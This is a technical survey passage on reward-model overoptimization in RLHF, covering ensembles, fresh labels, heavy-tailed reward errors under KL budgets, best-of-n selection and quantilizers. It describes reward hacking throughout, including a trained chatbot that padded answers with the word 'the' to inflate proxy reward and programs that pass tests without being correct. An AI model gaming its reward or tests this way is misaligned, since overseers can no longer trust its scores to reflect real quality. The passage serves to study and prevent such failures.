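In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed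 more than half the time.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the selecting model overrated the samples it chose, while models from other runs scored them much lower. The selecting model chose from at most 64 samples, or about 3 nats. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, and both kinds beat single models.

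Neither kind of ensemble removed the problem, because all members shared some errors. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. No rule for combining scores can detect an error that all members share. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used human comparisons, and people's habits can mislead every member in the same way. Random label flips have no consistent direction, which may be one reason ensembles looked better in the earlier experiment.

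Scores from different reward models also can't be combined directly, because comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores. Each model's scores for a given prompt can therefore be shifted by any constant, which makes the lowest or median score across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

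Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) gave one network three output layers and got about the same gold reward as with three separate models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), others have averaged the weights of several reward models, or given each ensemble member its own small set of added weights (LoRA), which worked better than separate output layers alone. Since these designs share most of a network, they have the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles with a common pretraining run.

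### Fresh labels between rounds

Instead of trying to get more from the same data, developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. They optimize for a while, have people compare answers from the new policy, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that the total distance d is split equally among k rounds, that α and β are the same in every round, and that distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

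d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new labels add βd·log k to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. With k rounds, the peak would move to k times the distance, and therefore k² times the KL, and the gain there would be k times as large. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once k was large enough to make the rounds very short, and they did not test its assumptions.

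Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia chatbot and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest chatbot's answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but the improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

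Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, that meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of the benefit came from having more data. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also helped a lot. Gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth under either method. Since training on only the latest comparisons kept their number the same, the improvement there must have come from labeling answers closer to those the policy was now giving.

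The best results came from restarting each round from the original base policy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula by Gao and colleagues assumes, the chatbot overoptimized again in the second round, and average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Every round ran for the full 6,000 training steps, whereas the formula spreads one distance over several short rounds, so this isn't quite a test of the formula. It does show that new labels may not be enough to recover a policy that has already gone far past its peak, so they should be collected before gold reward starts to fall.

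The theorem of Aouad and colleagues also doesn't cover fresh labels, because it assumes that all pairs are chosen in advance. They leave adaptive selection to future work. Choosing pairs based on earlier results can make each comparison more informative. With noiseless labels and every response admissible, a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses in M comparisons, while comparing every pair covers only about √(2M) responses with the same number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons, the expected gain is about 4.6σ with the tournament and 3.2σ with all pairs. The advantage would be smaller with noisy labels, because a single wrong label can eliminate the best response from the tournament.

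## What goes wrong with a KL budget when errors have heavy tails?

The guarantees for light tails all need the average of exp(tX) under the base policy to be finite for some positive t, where X is the error. If X has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite for every positive t, so the entropy inequality no longer limits the average error at any budget. Kwa and colleagues prove that no other inequality can limit it either, because a policy can have an arbitrarily large average error while its KL divergence from the base policy is almost zero.

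### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Their Theorem 1 covers any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε above 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

The proof constructs a distribution from a number c and a high threshold t. It multiplies the probability of every value above t by the same factor, so that X exceeds t with probability c/t, and shrinks the other probabilities slightly to compensate. Values above t average more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t)·t = c to the mean. In the limit of large t, the mean therefore rises by at least c.

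The KL divergence of the new distribution is at most

(c/t) · log( 1 / P(X > t) ),

where P(X > t) is the original tail probability. This goes to zero if log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, which is the definition of a heavy tail in other words. For a power law the logarithm grows only like log t. For an exponential error with rate 1 it equals t, so the cost stays near c nats however high the threshold. For a normal error the cost rises with t.

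The power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Errors above t average 1.5t under this law, so when c is 10, the mean rises by about 15 instead of 10.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average error | Largest rise for a normal error with the same standard deviation and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
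| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, whatever the size of its error. A normal error that rare is six standard deviations above its mean, while the power-law error is more than a thousand standard deviations above. With 0.15 nats, no policy can raise the average of a normal error by more than about half a standard deviation.

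The average error can rise by more than 15. If the new probability of exceeding t is 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the average error grows without limit as the KL divergence shrinks. At a threshold of a trillion, it rises by about 380 with a KL divergence of 15 billionths of a nat. The tail doesn't have to follow a power law either. For a standard lognormal error, with t = 1,000 and c = 10, the average rises by about 12 with a KL divergence of 0.21 nats.

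More recent theory hasn't solved this problem. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves new guarantees for learning with a KL penalty and an inexact model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work. Zhang and colleagues obtain finite bounds for some heavy tails by limiting a divergence other than KL.

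### From a distribution to a chatbot

Theorem 3 extends the construction in Theorem 1 from probability distributions over numbers to policies, such as a chatbot that writes one token at a time. It applies to any process in which each action leads to a known next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Writing an answer fits this description because each token is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished text.

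The proof multiplies the probability of every answer that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. Because the factor depends only on the score, the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for answers as for scores. The new policy gives each next token the probability it has among the reweighted answers that begin with the same text. The average divergence per token is no larger than the total, so the result also holds for a budget measured per token.

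Suppose an exploit is one particular ten-token answer, and the base policy picks the right token with probability 12.6% at each step. The base policy then produces the whole answer about once in a billion tries. A new policy that produces it 1% of the time raises the probability of the first token from 12.6% to only 13.5%. If the first two tokens are right, it gives the third a probability of 47%, and after four it gives the fifth 98%. So the new policy behaves almost normally at the start of an answer, but once it has produced the first four tokens of the exploit, it almost always finishes it.

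### What fails, and what "catastrophic" means

Corollary 1 combines this construction with the light-tail guarantee. If true reward V is light-tailed and the errors make proxy reward U heavy-tailed, some policies have near-zero KL divergence, arbitrarily high proxy reward, and, in the limit, true reward no higher than the base policy's. The corollary doesn't require the error to be independent of true reward.

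In the power-law example, suppose true reward V is normally distributed. At 0.0003 nats, proxy reward can rise by 15, while average V can change by at most 0.024 standard deviations. The KL budget still limits the change in V, but with heavy-tailed errors it doesn't limit how much the average error can rise, so a proxy gain of any size is compatible with no true gain.

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests something worse than ending up where one started. A commenter on the earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, objected that this outcome isn't very bad, and that a developer might read the theorem as a promise that optimization does no harm. The reply was that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another, and that the starting point may itself be bad. A company would not want to release a base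 model that hasn't yet learned to behave well, and random behavior from a very capable model could be disastrous.

### Selecting the highest scores

The essay's result concerns selection above a cutoff, as in Theorem 6, and again assumes that error and true reward are independent. Kwa and colleagues include the result in their paper as Theorem 5. It has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors must exceed a very high value about twice as often as one error does, because a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
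- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, so that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold goes to infinity.

An output can score high because it is good, because its error is large, or through some of both. With normal distributions, a mix is most likely because extreme values of either are so rare. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately large ones, and if the error has the heavier tail, the extreme value is almost always the error. With the power-law error above and a threshold of 100, an output with V = 0 passes if its error exceeds 100, and an output with V = 2 passes if its error exceeds 98. The second output is only 6% more likely to pass, so the selection hardly favors better outputs.

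The theorem describes only the limit. For V standard normal and independent of the power-law error, the whole curve looks like this:

| Share of outputs selected | KL (nats) | Average true reward, power-law error | Average true reward, normal error with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 2.8% | 3.6 | 1.11 | 1.74 |
| 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.77 | 1.99 |
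| 0.11% | 6.8 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.03 | 3.74 |

At 1.2 nats, the proxy with heavy-tailed error does better than the one with normal error, because most of its errors are small. A developer who tested only mild selection would see no warning.

Kwa and colleagues also ran their best-of-n simulation with three heavy-tailed error distributions (a lognormal and two Student t-distributions), each combined with two distributions for the true reward V. In five of the six cases, true reward began to decline between 100 and 1,000 samples, or about 4 to 6 nats. In the sixth, where the error's tail was most like V's, true reward peaked only near the limit of 65,536 samples. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true reward never rose noticeably above its starting level.

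*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes a goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law error. The average goal again improves at first, then falls back to its starting value. Among the top scores, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated because a worse output needs a larger error to pass, and with a power law the average amount by which an error exceeds a threshold grows with the threshold.

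The paper draws a rule of thumb from this case: selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These two fractions correspond to KL divergences of 2.0 and 4.6 nats. The rule doesn't generalize well. In the normal example above, the correlation is 0.76 and the rule's limit is the top 87%, but true reward keeps rising until roughly the top 9%. In the paper's numerical calculations with a lognormal error, the goal appeared to rise, fall and rise again, but the paper gives no proof and warns that the calculations may be unreliable.

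### Errors that depend on true reward

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the essay's technical appendix, shows that if the error is independent of the true reward V, selecting outputs with proxy reward of at least any threshold t can't lower average V below the base policy's average. Among outputs with error x, selection keeps those with V of at least t − x, and cutting off the bottom of a distribution never lowers its average. Because V has the same distribution at every x, the average over all selected outputs is also at least the base policy's.

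Without independence, the floor disappears, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The appendix constructs a case in which the error is a large positive or negative amount with equal probability. For example, let the true reward V follow a two-sided exponential distribution with mean 0, and suppose the score is exact for good outputs, while a bad output with true reward −v has an error of +v² or −v². An output with V = −10 then scores either 90 or −110. Outputs with V = 90 are far rarer than outputs with V = −10, so nearly everything that scores above 90 has a true reward of −10 or less. Selecting only outputs that score above 90 gives an average true reward of −11 and uses 11.4 nats of KL divergence.

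Even if the errors have the same small variance at every level of quality, the average goal can go to minus infinity as the threshold on the proxy rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves this with a goal that has an exponential lower tail and power-law errors whose tails are slightly thicker for worse outputs. A KL budget would still limit the loss in this example because the goal's lower tail is exponential.

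Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study an exponentially distributed goal with mean 1. The errors follow a power law overall and tend to be larger for worse outputs. Selection then drives the average goal to 0, its lowest possible value. If the error has the tail 1/x³, keeping scores above 30 selects about one output in 27,000 and leaves an average goal of about 1/27,000. A lighter power-law tail makes the goal fall faster here, because a given large error then tends to come from a worse output. So the damage doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is. The paper gives no result for dependent errors with a heavy-tailed goal.

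### Would training find such a policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that these policies exist but don't show that training leads to them. With a KL penalty and an unbounded heavy-tailed proxy, no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues describe the policies with almost no KL divergence as one family among many that score well. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true reward might grow too.

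Reinforcement learning also learns only from the answers it samples. With the power-law error, the largest error in a million answers from the base policy would typically be about 100, and a one-in-a-billion exploit would probably not appear. Training would have to reach the extreme errors through smaller ones, unless the chatbot generalized to them.

The argument is stronger for a capped KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severe each exploit is. Under a fixed cap, making the exploits more severe raises proxy reward most, but the AI must offset the extra KL by exploiting less often or giving up quality. Once proxy reward is large, giving up quality reduces it far less than exploiting less often would, so they expect true reward to end up near the base policy's level.

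A calculation supports this for independent errors. It assumes that true reward V is standard normal, that the power law is cut off at an error of one million so that an optimal policy exists, and that the KL budget is 1 nat. The optimal policy then chooses outputs with errors close to the maximum about 2.6% of the time. Its average proxy reward rises by about 25,000, while its average true reward rises by 0.00004. Using the whole budget to increase true reward would have raised it by 1.4.

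A developer might instead apply a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, to the average proxy reward and subtract the KL divergence from the result. Kwa and colleagues show that this makes things worse. A policy with very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence scores close to the maximum on this objective, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the base policy and gains almost no true reward.

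Bounding the score of each answer works better, since it gives the proxy a light tail. If the score can't exceed 100, a policy that exploits the reward model 1% of the time gains about 1 instead of 15. Researchers training agents on Atari games have long clipped score changes to between −1 and 1. But clipping is only safe when the extreme values don't matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

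Kwa and colleagues also ran PPO on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and, to get the proxy reward, added a term based on how often the answer contained the word "the". The training adjusted the KL penalty to hold a target and did not clip rewards. Midway through, the chatbot wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later, its answers contained very little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Answers had at most 256 tokens, so the added term must have grown far faster than the count. The paper illustrates the result with two sample answers and doesn't claim that it is inevitable, since other settings, such as clipping, would have prevented it. The experiment shows that a penalty aimed at a KL target can fail in ordinary training if the error is extreme enough and easy to find.

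*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 forum version of the argument, warned that the rare exploits could make it impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its behavior. A commenter replied that training would have to sample the exploits to learn them, and that their rewards would stand out. In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, someone who reads 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing an exploit, but in a log of the scores an exploit would appear as a value above a million among values mostly below 10. The post now says "difficult" instead of "impossible". Kwa still worries about future training methods that generalize to exploits they never sampled, or whose internal rewards people can't inspect.

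### When true reward has heavy tails too

Corollary 1 assumes that V is light-tailed. Another commenter on the same post asked what happens if V and X are both heavy-tailed, and Kwa replied that anything can happen, because KL divergence places essentially no limit on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. With almost no KL divergence, the true reward V could go to infinity while the error X stayed finite or went to minus infinity, or the reverse could happen.

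He said that a prediction requires an assumption about how V and X are related and a different model of optimization. If they are independent and optimization means selecting above a threshold, then as the threshold rises, the quantity with the heavier tail goes to infinity and the other returns to its base average, unless the tails are very similar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds the same pattern for two power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, its correlation with the proxy among the top scores approaches 1, and if the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative. But the correlation can stay positive until selection is very strong. With a goal tail of 1/x⁶, an error tail of 1/x^2.5 and an error standard deviation 256 times smaller than the goal's, it turned negative only around the top one in four million, or 15 nats.

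The commenter expected V and X to have tails of about the same weight, and concluded that almost nothing could be predicted without independence. Kwa agreed that independence is unrealistic, but he expects errors to have the heavier tail by default. He reasons that reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high values, and that most metrics work only because people notice and fix them when they stop tracking the goal. Since the error would not be independent of true reward, the result would depend mainly on how good the outputs with extremely high errors are.

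The protection that remained in Corollary 1 fails if V has a heavy lower tail, because Theorem 1 applies to losses as well as to errors. If disasters of size x or more have probability 1/x³, some policy lowers average true reward by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, and no KL budget above zero rules out a larger loss.

Whether optimization leads there depends on how the proxy scores disasters. If the proxy ignores them, each disaster produces an error as large as the loss, so the upper tail of X mirrors the lower tail of V even though the proxy scores look harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* raises this possibility but calls its discussion speculative. Suppose 0.1% of a trading agent's trades are reckless and lose 10,000 on average, and the proxy scores them slightly above ordinary trades. If optimization raises their share to 1%, the KL divergence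 is 0.014 nats, and average true reward falls by about 90.

Kwa concluded that people shouldn't train AIs to maximize a fixed, heavy-tailed reward. He acknowledged that errors might stay smaller than true reward if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept learning from new data.

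## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

A KL budget protects true reward much better when errors have light tails, so it matters whether the errors of real reward models do. Extreme errors are hard to measure because that requires knowing the true reward of outputs that almost never occur. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured the proxy reward instead. They sampled scores from two open reward models, searched one for extreme scores, and found tails that look light.

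### Reading a tail from a sample

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot plots the sorted values of a sample against the values a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the points form a straight line, the two distributions have the same shape. In 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution, the 100th-largest, 10th-largest and largest values are typically about 5.7, 8.0 and 10.3, which are evenly spaced. The corresponding values are about 6.7, 14 and 31 for a power law with tail probability 1/x³, and 2.7, 3.4 and 4.0 for a standard normal. Plotted against the exponential, the power law therefore curves upward and the normal curves downward.

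The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest values by the next largest value after them, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law 1/xᵃ the result approaches 1/a, so it is about a third for 1/x³. For a light tail it approaches 0, but slowly. With 30,000 exponential draws it is still about 0.15 at k = 100 and 0.20 at k = 500, and 0.20 is also what a true power law of 1/x⁵ would give. Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes values from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold.

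The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 5 to every exponential draw lowers the estimate at k = 100 from 0.15 to 0.09. This complicates using the estimate on reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero.

A sample of n outputs also gives almost no information about outputs much rarer than one in n. For example, a sample of 30,000 has a 99.997% chance of missing the one-in-a-billion exploit described earlier.

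In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for best-of-n. Suppose that true reward lies between 0 and 1 and that a reward model makes arbitrary errors on one answer in a million. Those errors change the average true reward of best-of-256 by at most 0.00026. But if they are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, true reward must eventually return to the base policy's average as n grows. So no finite set of samples can show that best-of-n will keep improving beyond the n tested. In one of their simulations, the errors had a heavy tail, like 1/x³⁰, yet true reward rose all the way to n = 512.

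### Random text, chatbot text and a search

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential Q-Q plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest, but an exponential tail could also produce this pattern.

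Kwa and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. The scores were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The exponential Q-Q plot curved downward and the Hill estimate never leveled off, both suggesting a light upper tail. They give this result more weight than the one from random tokens because a chatbot is a more reasonable base policy.

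They also searched directly for extreme scores using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens in a sequence, guided by the reward model's gradients, to raise the score. It is a faster version of a technique for finding text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The search ran for 1,000 iterations.

The best sequence scored 2.24, and the logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately α·log(α/q), where α is the new probability and q the old one:

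0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper prints a minus sign in front of 1,339.70, which would make the KL divergence negative, but its result of 13.35 is correct. The other half of the sum, the gain in average proxy reward, also has a sign problem. The paper gives it as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but that expression equals 0.0190. The result would be 0.0257 if Llama's average score were −0.3329. Either way, the gain is roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

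That is a very poor result for 13 nats of KL divergence. Sampling only from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would take the same KL divergence, and if the scores are normal, those outputs average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

An exploit is dangerous when it adds a lot of proxy reward per nat of KL divergence. One that scores Δ above average adds Δ/log(α/q) per nat, which is less than 0.002 for this sequence. The heavy-tail theorems require outputs for which this ratio grows without limit. A sequence this rare would have to score more than 1,300 above average to add even 1 point per nat.

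### What the light tails leave open

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured rewards, not errors. They consider light-tailed scores strong evidence of light-tailed errors, since otherwise heavy tails in the true reward V and the error X would have to cancel out. This inference holds if true reward has no heavy tail on the low end. That assumption is reasonable for summaries or casual conversation, but weaker for an agent that can cause disasters while still getting ordinary-looking scores.

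They also say that they searched only part of the space of possible sequences, so they can't rule out a heavier tail. Their search seems to have been weak because it aimed only for a high score and ended with text that Llama would almost never write. The text's negative log-probability under Llama averages about 10 nats per token, roughly the same as for tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A search for high scores among more plausible texts would be a better test.

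Finally, they tested only two models, both from around 2023. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data. Zhang's team had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for their own experiments. They add that unfamiliar inputs or poor calibration could still produce rare, very high scores.

### How true reward can fall when every tail is light

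Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward can't explain the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the downturns to errors that depend on true reward, though they didn't measure this dependence. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that high scores would no longer favor bad outputs.

A simple case, in which each answer is either right or wrong, shows how the dependence could work. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The best wrong answer catches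 up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong answers, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the formula gives n ≈ 7. If it is 1.3, n ≈ 260, and if it is 1.2, n ≈ 270,000. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.2, a small change that would be hard to notice in a sample, moves the crossover from about 1 nat to more than 11.

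The formula gives only a rough scale, not where accuracy peaks. With a standard deviation of 1.3 and half of all answers right, accuracy is highest (73%) for answers at the edge of the top 5% of scores. It drops below 50% only in about the top 0.015%.

In the earlier counterexample, normal errors affected only mediocre outputs. Gui and colleagues extend it to errors that are widest at any one level of true reward, and show that outputs at that level then receive almost all of the extreme scores. They simulated errors that are widest for the worst outputs, and in four of six settings true reward had started to fall by n = 512. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

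### Adjusting selection to the scores

Two 2026 papers use the top of the score distribution to decide how hard to optimize. *Best-of-Tails*, published in March, uses only the scores, which are available for every prompt. It scales them to the range 0 to 1 and assumes that the share of answers within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). A prompt has a "heavy tail" if κ is large, meaning that many answers score near the maximum. With κ = 3, 10% of answers are within 0.001 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5, one in a million is. Kwa and colleagues tested for a different property, a small number of outputs with enormous scores.

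The method draws n answers and estimates κ from the top √n scores, by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score). It then computes

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts, and picks an answer at random with weight [1 + (α − 1)λU]^(1/(α−1)). When α is close to 1, this is exponential tilting. When α = 2, the weight grows only linearly with the score. At λ = 10, tilting makes an answer with a score of 1 about 148 times as likely as one with a score of 0.5. The linear rule makes it 1.8 times as likely, and α = 1.5 makes it 2.9 times as likely. Prompts with many near-maximum answers therefore get gentler selection.

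The theoretical case for this rule compares only upper bounds on regret. The experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice problems with checkable answers, three chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. Another set of experiments used 805 open-ended prompts and treated a separate reward model as the true reward. As n rose to 1,024 (5.9 nats), accuracy typically rose and then fell under best-of-n and exponential tilting, and leveled off early under the linear rule. The adaptive rule generally peaked higher than the linear rule without the later fall, though in some combinations it only matched the better of the two.

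The paper doesn't compare the adaptive rule with a fixed intermediate α, such as 1.5, so the benefit may come from using a middle value rather than from measuring the tail. The estimates are also noisy below about 50 samples. In addition, κ depends on the maximum score, and most reward models don't have one. If the two highest scores are 0.99 and 0.90 and k = 1, an assumed maximum of 1 gives an estimate of log(0.10/0.01) = 2.3, while an assumed maximum of 1.1 gives 0.6.

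### Checking true reward at the top ranks

Gui and colleagues, writing in October, check whether true reward still rises with the proxy at the top of the range. This requires true rewards for a sample of answers, but it depends only on how the reward model ranks them, so shifting or rescaling the scores changes nothing. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

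∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than Q.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot first wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 grade-school ones, and four reward models scored them. With questions and answers in the normal format, no reward model showed a statistically significant downturn in accuracy up to n = 256, or 4.5 nats. When one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, received only the answer, presented as if it were the user's message, accuracy on the competition problems peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. With the normal format and "[Question omitted]" in place of the question, accuracy did not fall significantly. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to matter more than the missing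 question.

They then took public data with 32 answers per prompt from four chatbots, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. For each of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in only six combinations, all in programming.

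| Reward model | Right program scored above wrong one | Accuracy of top four minus all 32 (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

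Kwa and colleagues found that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha had light-tailed scores. When another group used it to pick the best of 32 answers to programming problems, accuracy was 16.5 points lower than when picking at random. The two groups scored different kinds of text, but the comparison suggests that a light tail is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize.

These failures also have little to do with extreme scores. All six reward models ranked right and wrong programs at about chance level or worse, and four did best with no selection. Their errors are common, so a small KL budget offers little protection. The top-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong ones and more likely to include a documentation comment. This is consistent with the reward models giving polished-looking code higher scores, but doesn't prove it.

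Gui and colleagues also tested whether the check can predict where a lower n would help. They used half of the prompts to choose a cap on n and the other half to measure its effect. The check predicted when the cap would reliably help, with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranked right answers above wrong ones, did about as well, at 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which requires no true rewards, had an AUC of only 0.36. This is a reason to doubt methods that rely on scores alone, though the spread is a cruder measure than the κ in *Best-of-Tails*. Gui and colleagues couldn't test that method on these data because the scores had no known maximum.

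The caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average across all 65. Soft best-of-n, applied to the ranks, did nearly as well. With 32 answers per prompt, the data cover only 2.5 nats, so accuracy in the other 59 combinations might still fall at larger budgets.

Neither group measured the rewards of agents that act over many steps. When an automated test supplies a pass-or-fail reward, as it can for code and mathematics, the error can only be −1, 0 or 1, so its tail is light. A policy can still exploit such a reward. If one program in a thousand from the base policy passes the tests without being correct, a policy with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base policy can produce only such programs.

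## Do other limits on optimization give stronger guarantees?

A policy can stay within a KL budget and still make a rare exploit millions of times more likely. Other limits restrict the density ratio more directly. Quantilizers cap it, and some penalties weigh large ratios much more heavily than KL does.

### A ceiling on the density ratio

A quantilizer with fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times likelier than the base policy does. Let h be the harm that an output does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

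E_π[h] = E₀[(π/π₀) · h] ≤ (1/q) · E₀[h].

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, or ten times for q = 0.1. The only assumption about the distribution of harm is that its average under the base policy is finite. The bound holds whether or not the proxy detects the harm.

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep to such a limit on expected harm. This is because a developer who knows only the base policy's average harm doesn't know which outputs cause it. All of it might come from the output whose density ratio the new policy raises most, so guaranteeing at most 1/q times the harm requires every density ratio to be at most 1/q. With ratios capped at 1/q, the policy with the most proxy reward gives the highest-reward outputs as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum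 to 1, which happens at the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs.

Best-of-n has a ceiling of n because an output can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. By the same reasoning, a mixture of the two methods, which draws N outputs and picks one at random from the m best, makes no output more than N/m times likelier. Picking from the best ten of 1,480 draws gives a ceiling of 148, which is a workable quantilizer if generating 1,480 samples per answer is practical. Building the same behavior into a model's weights is harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

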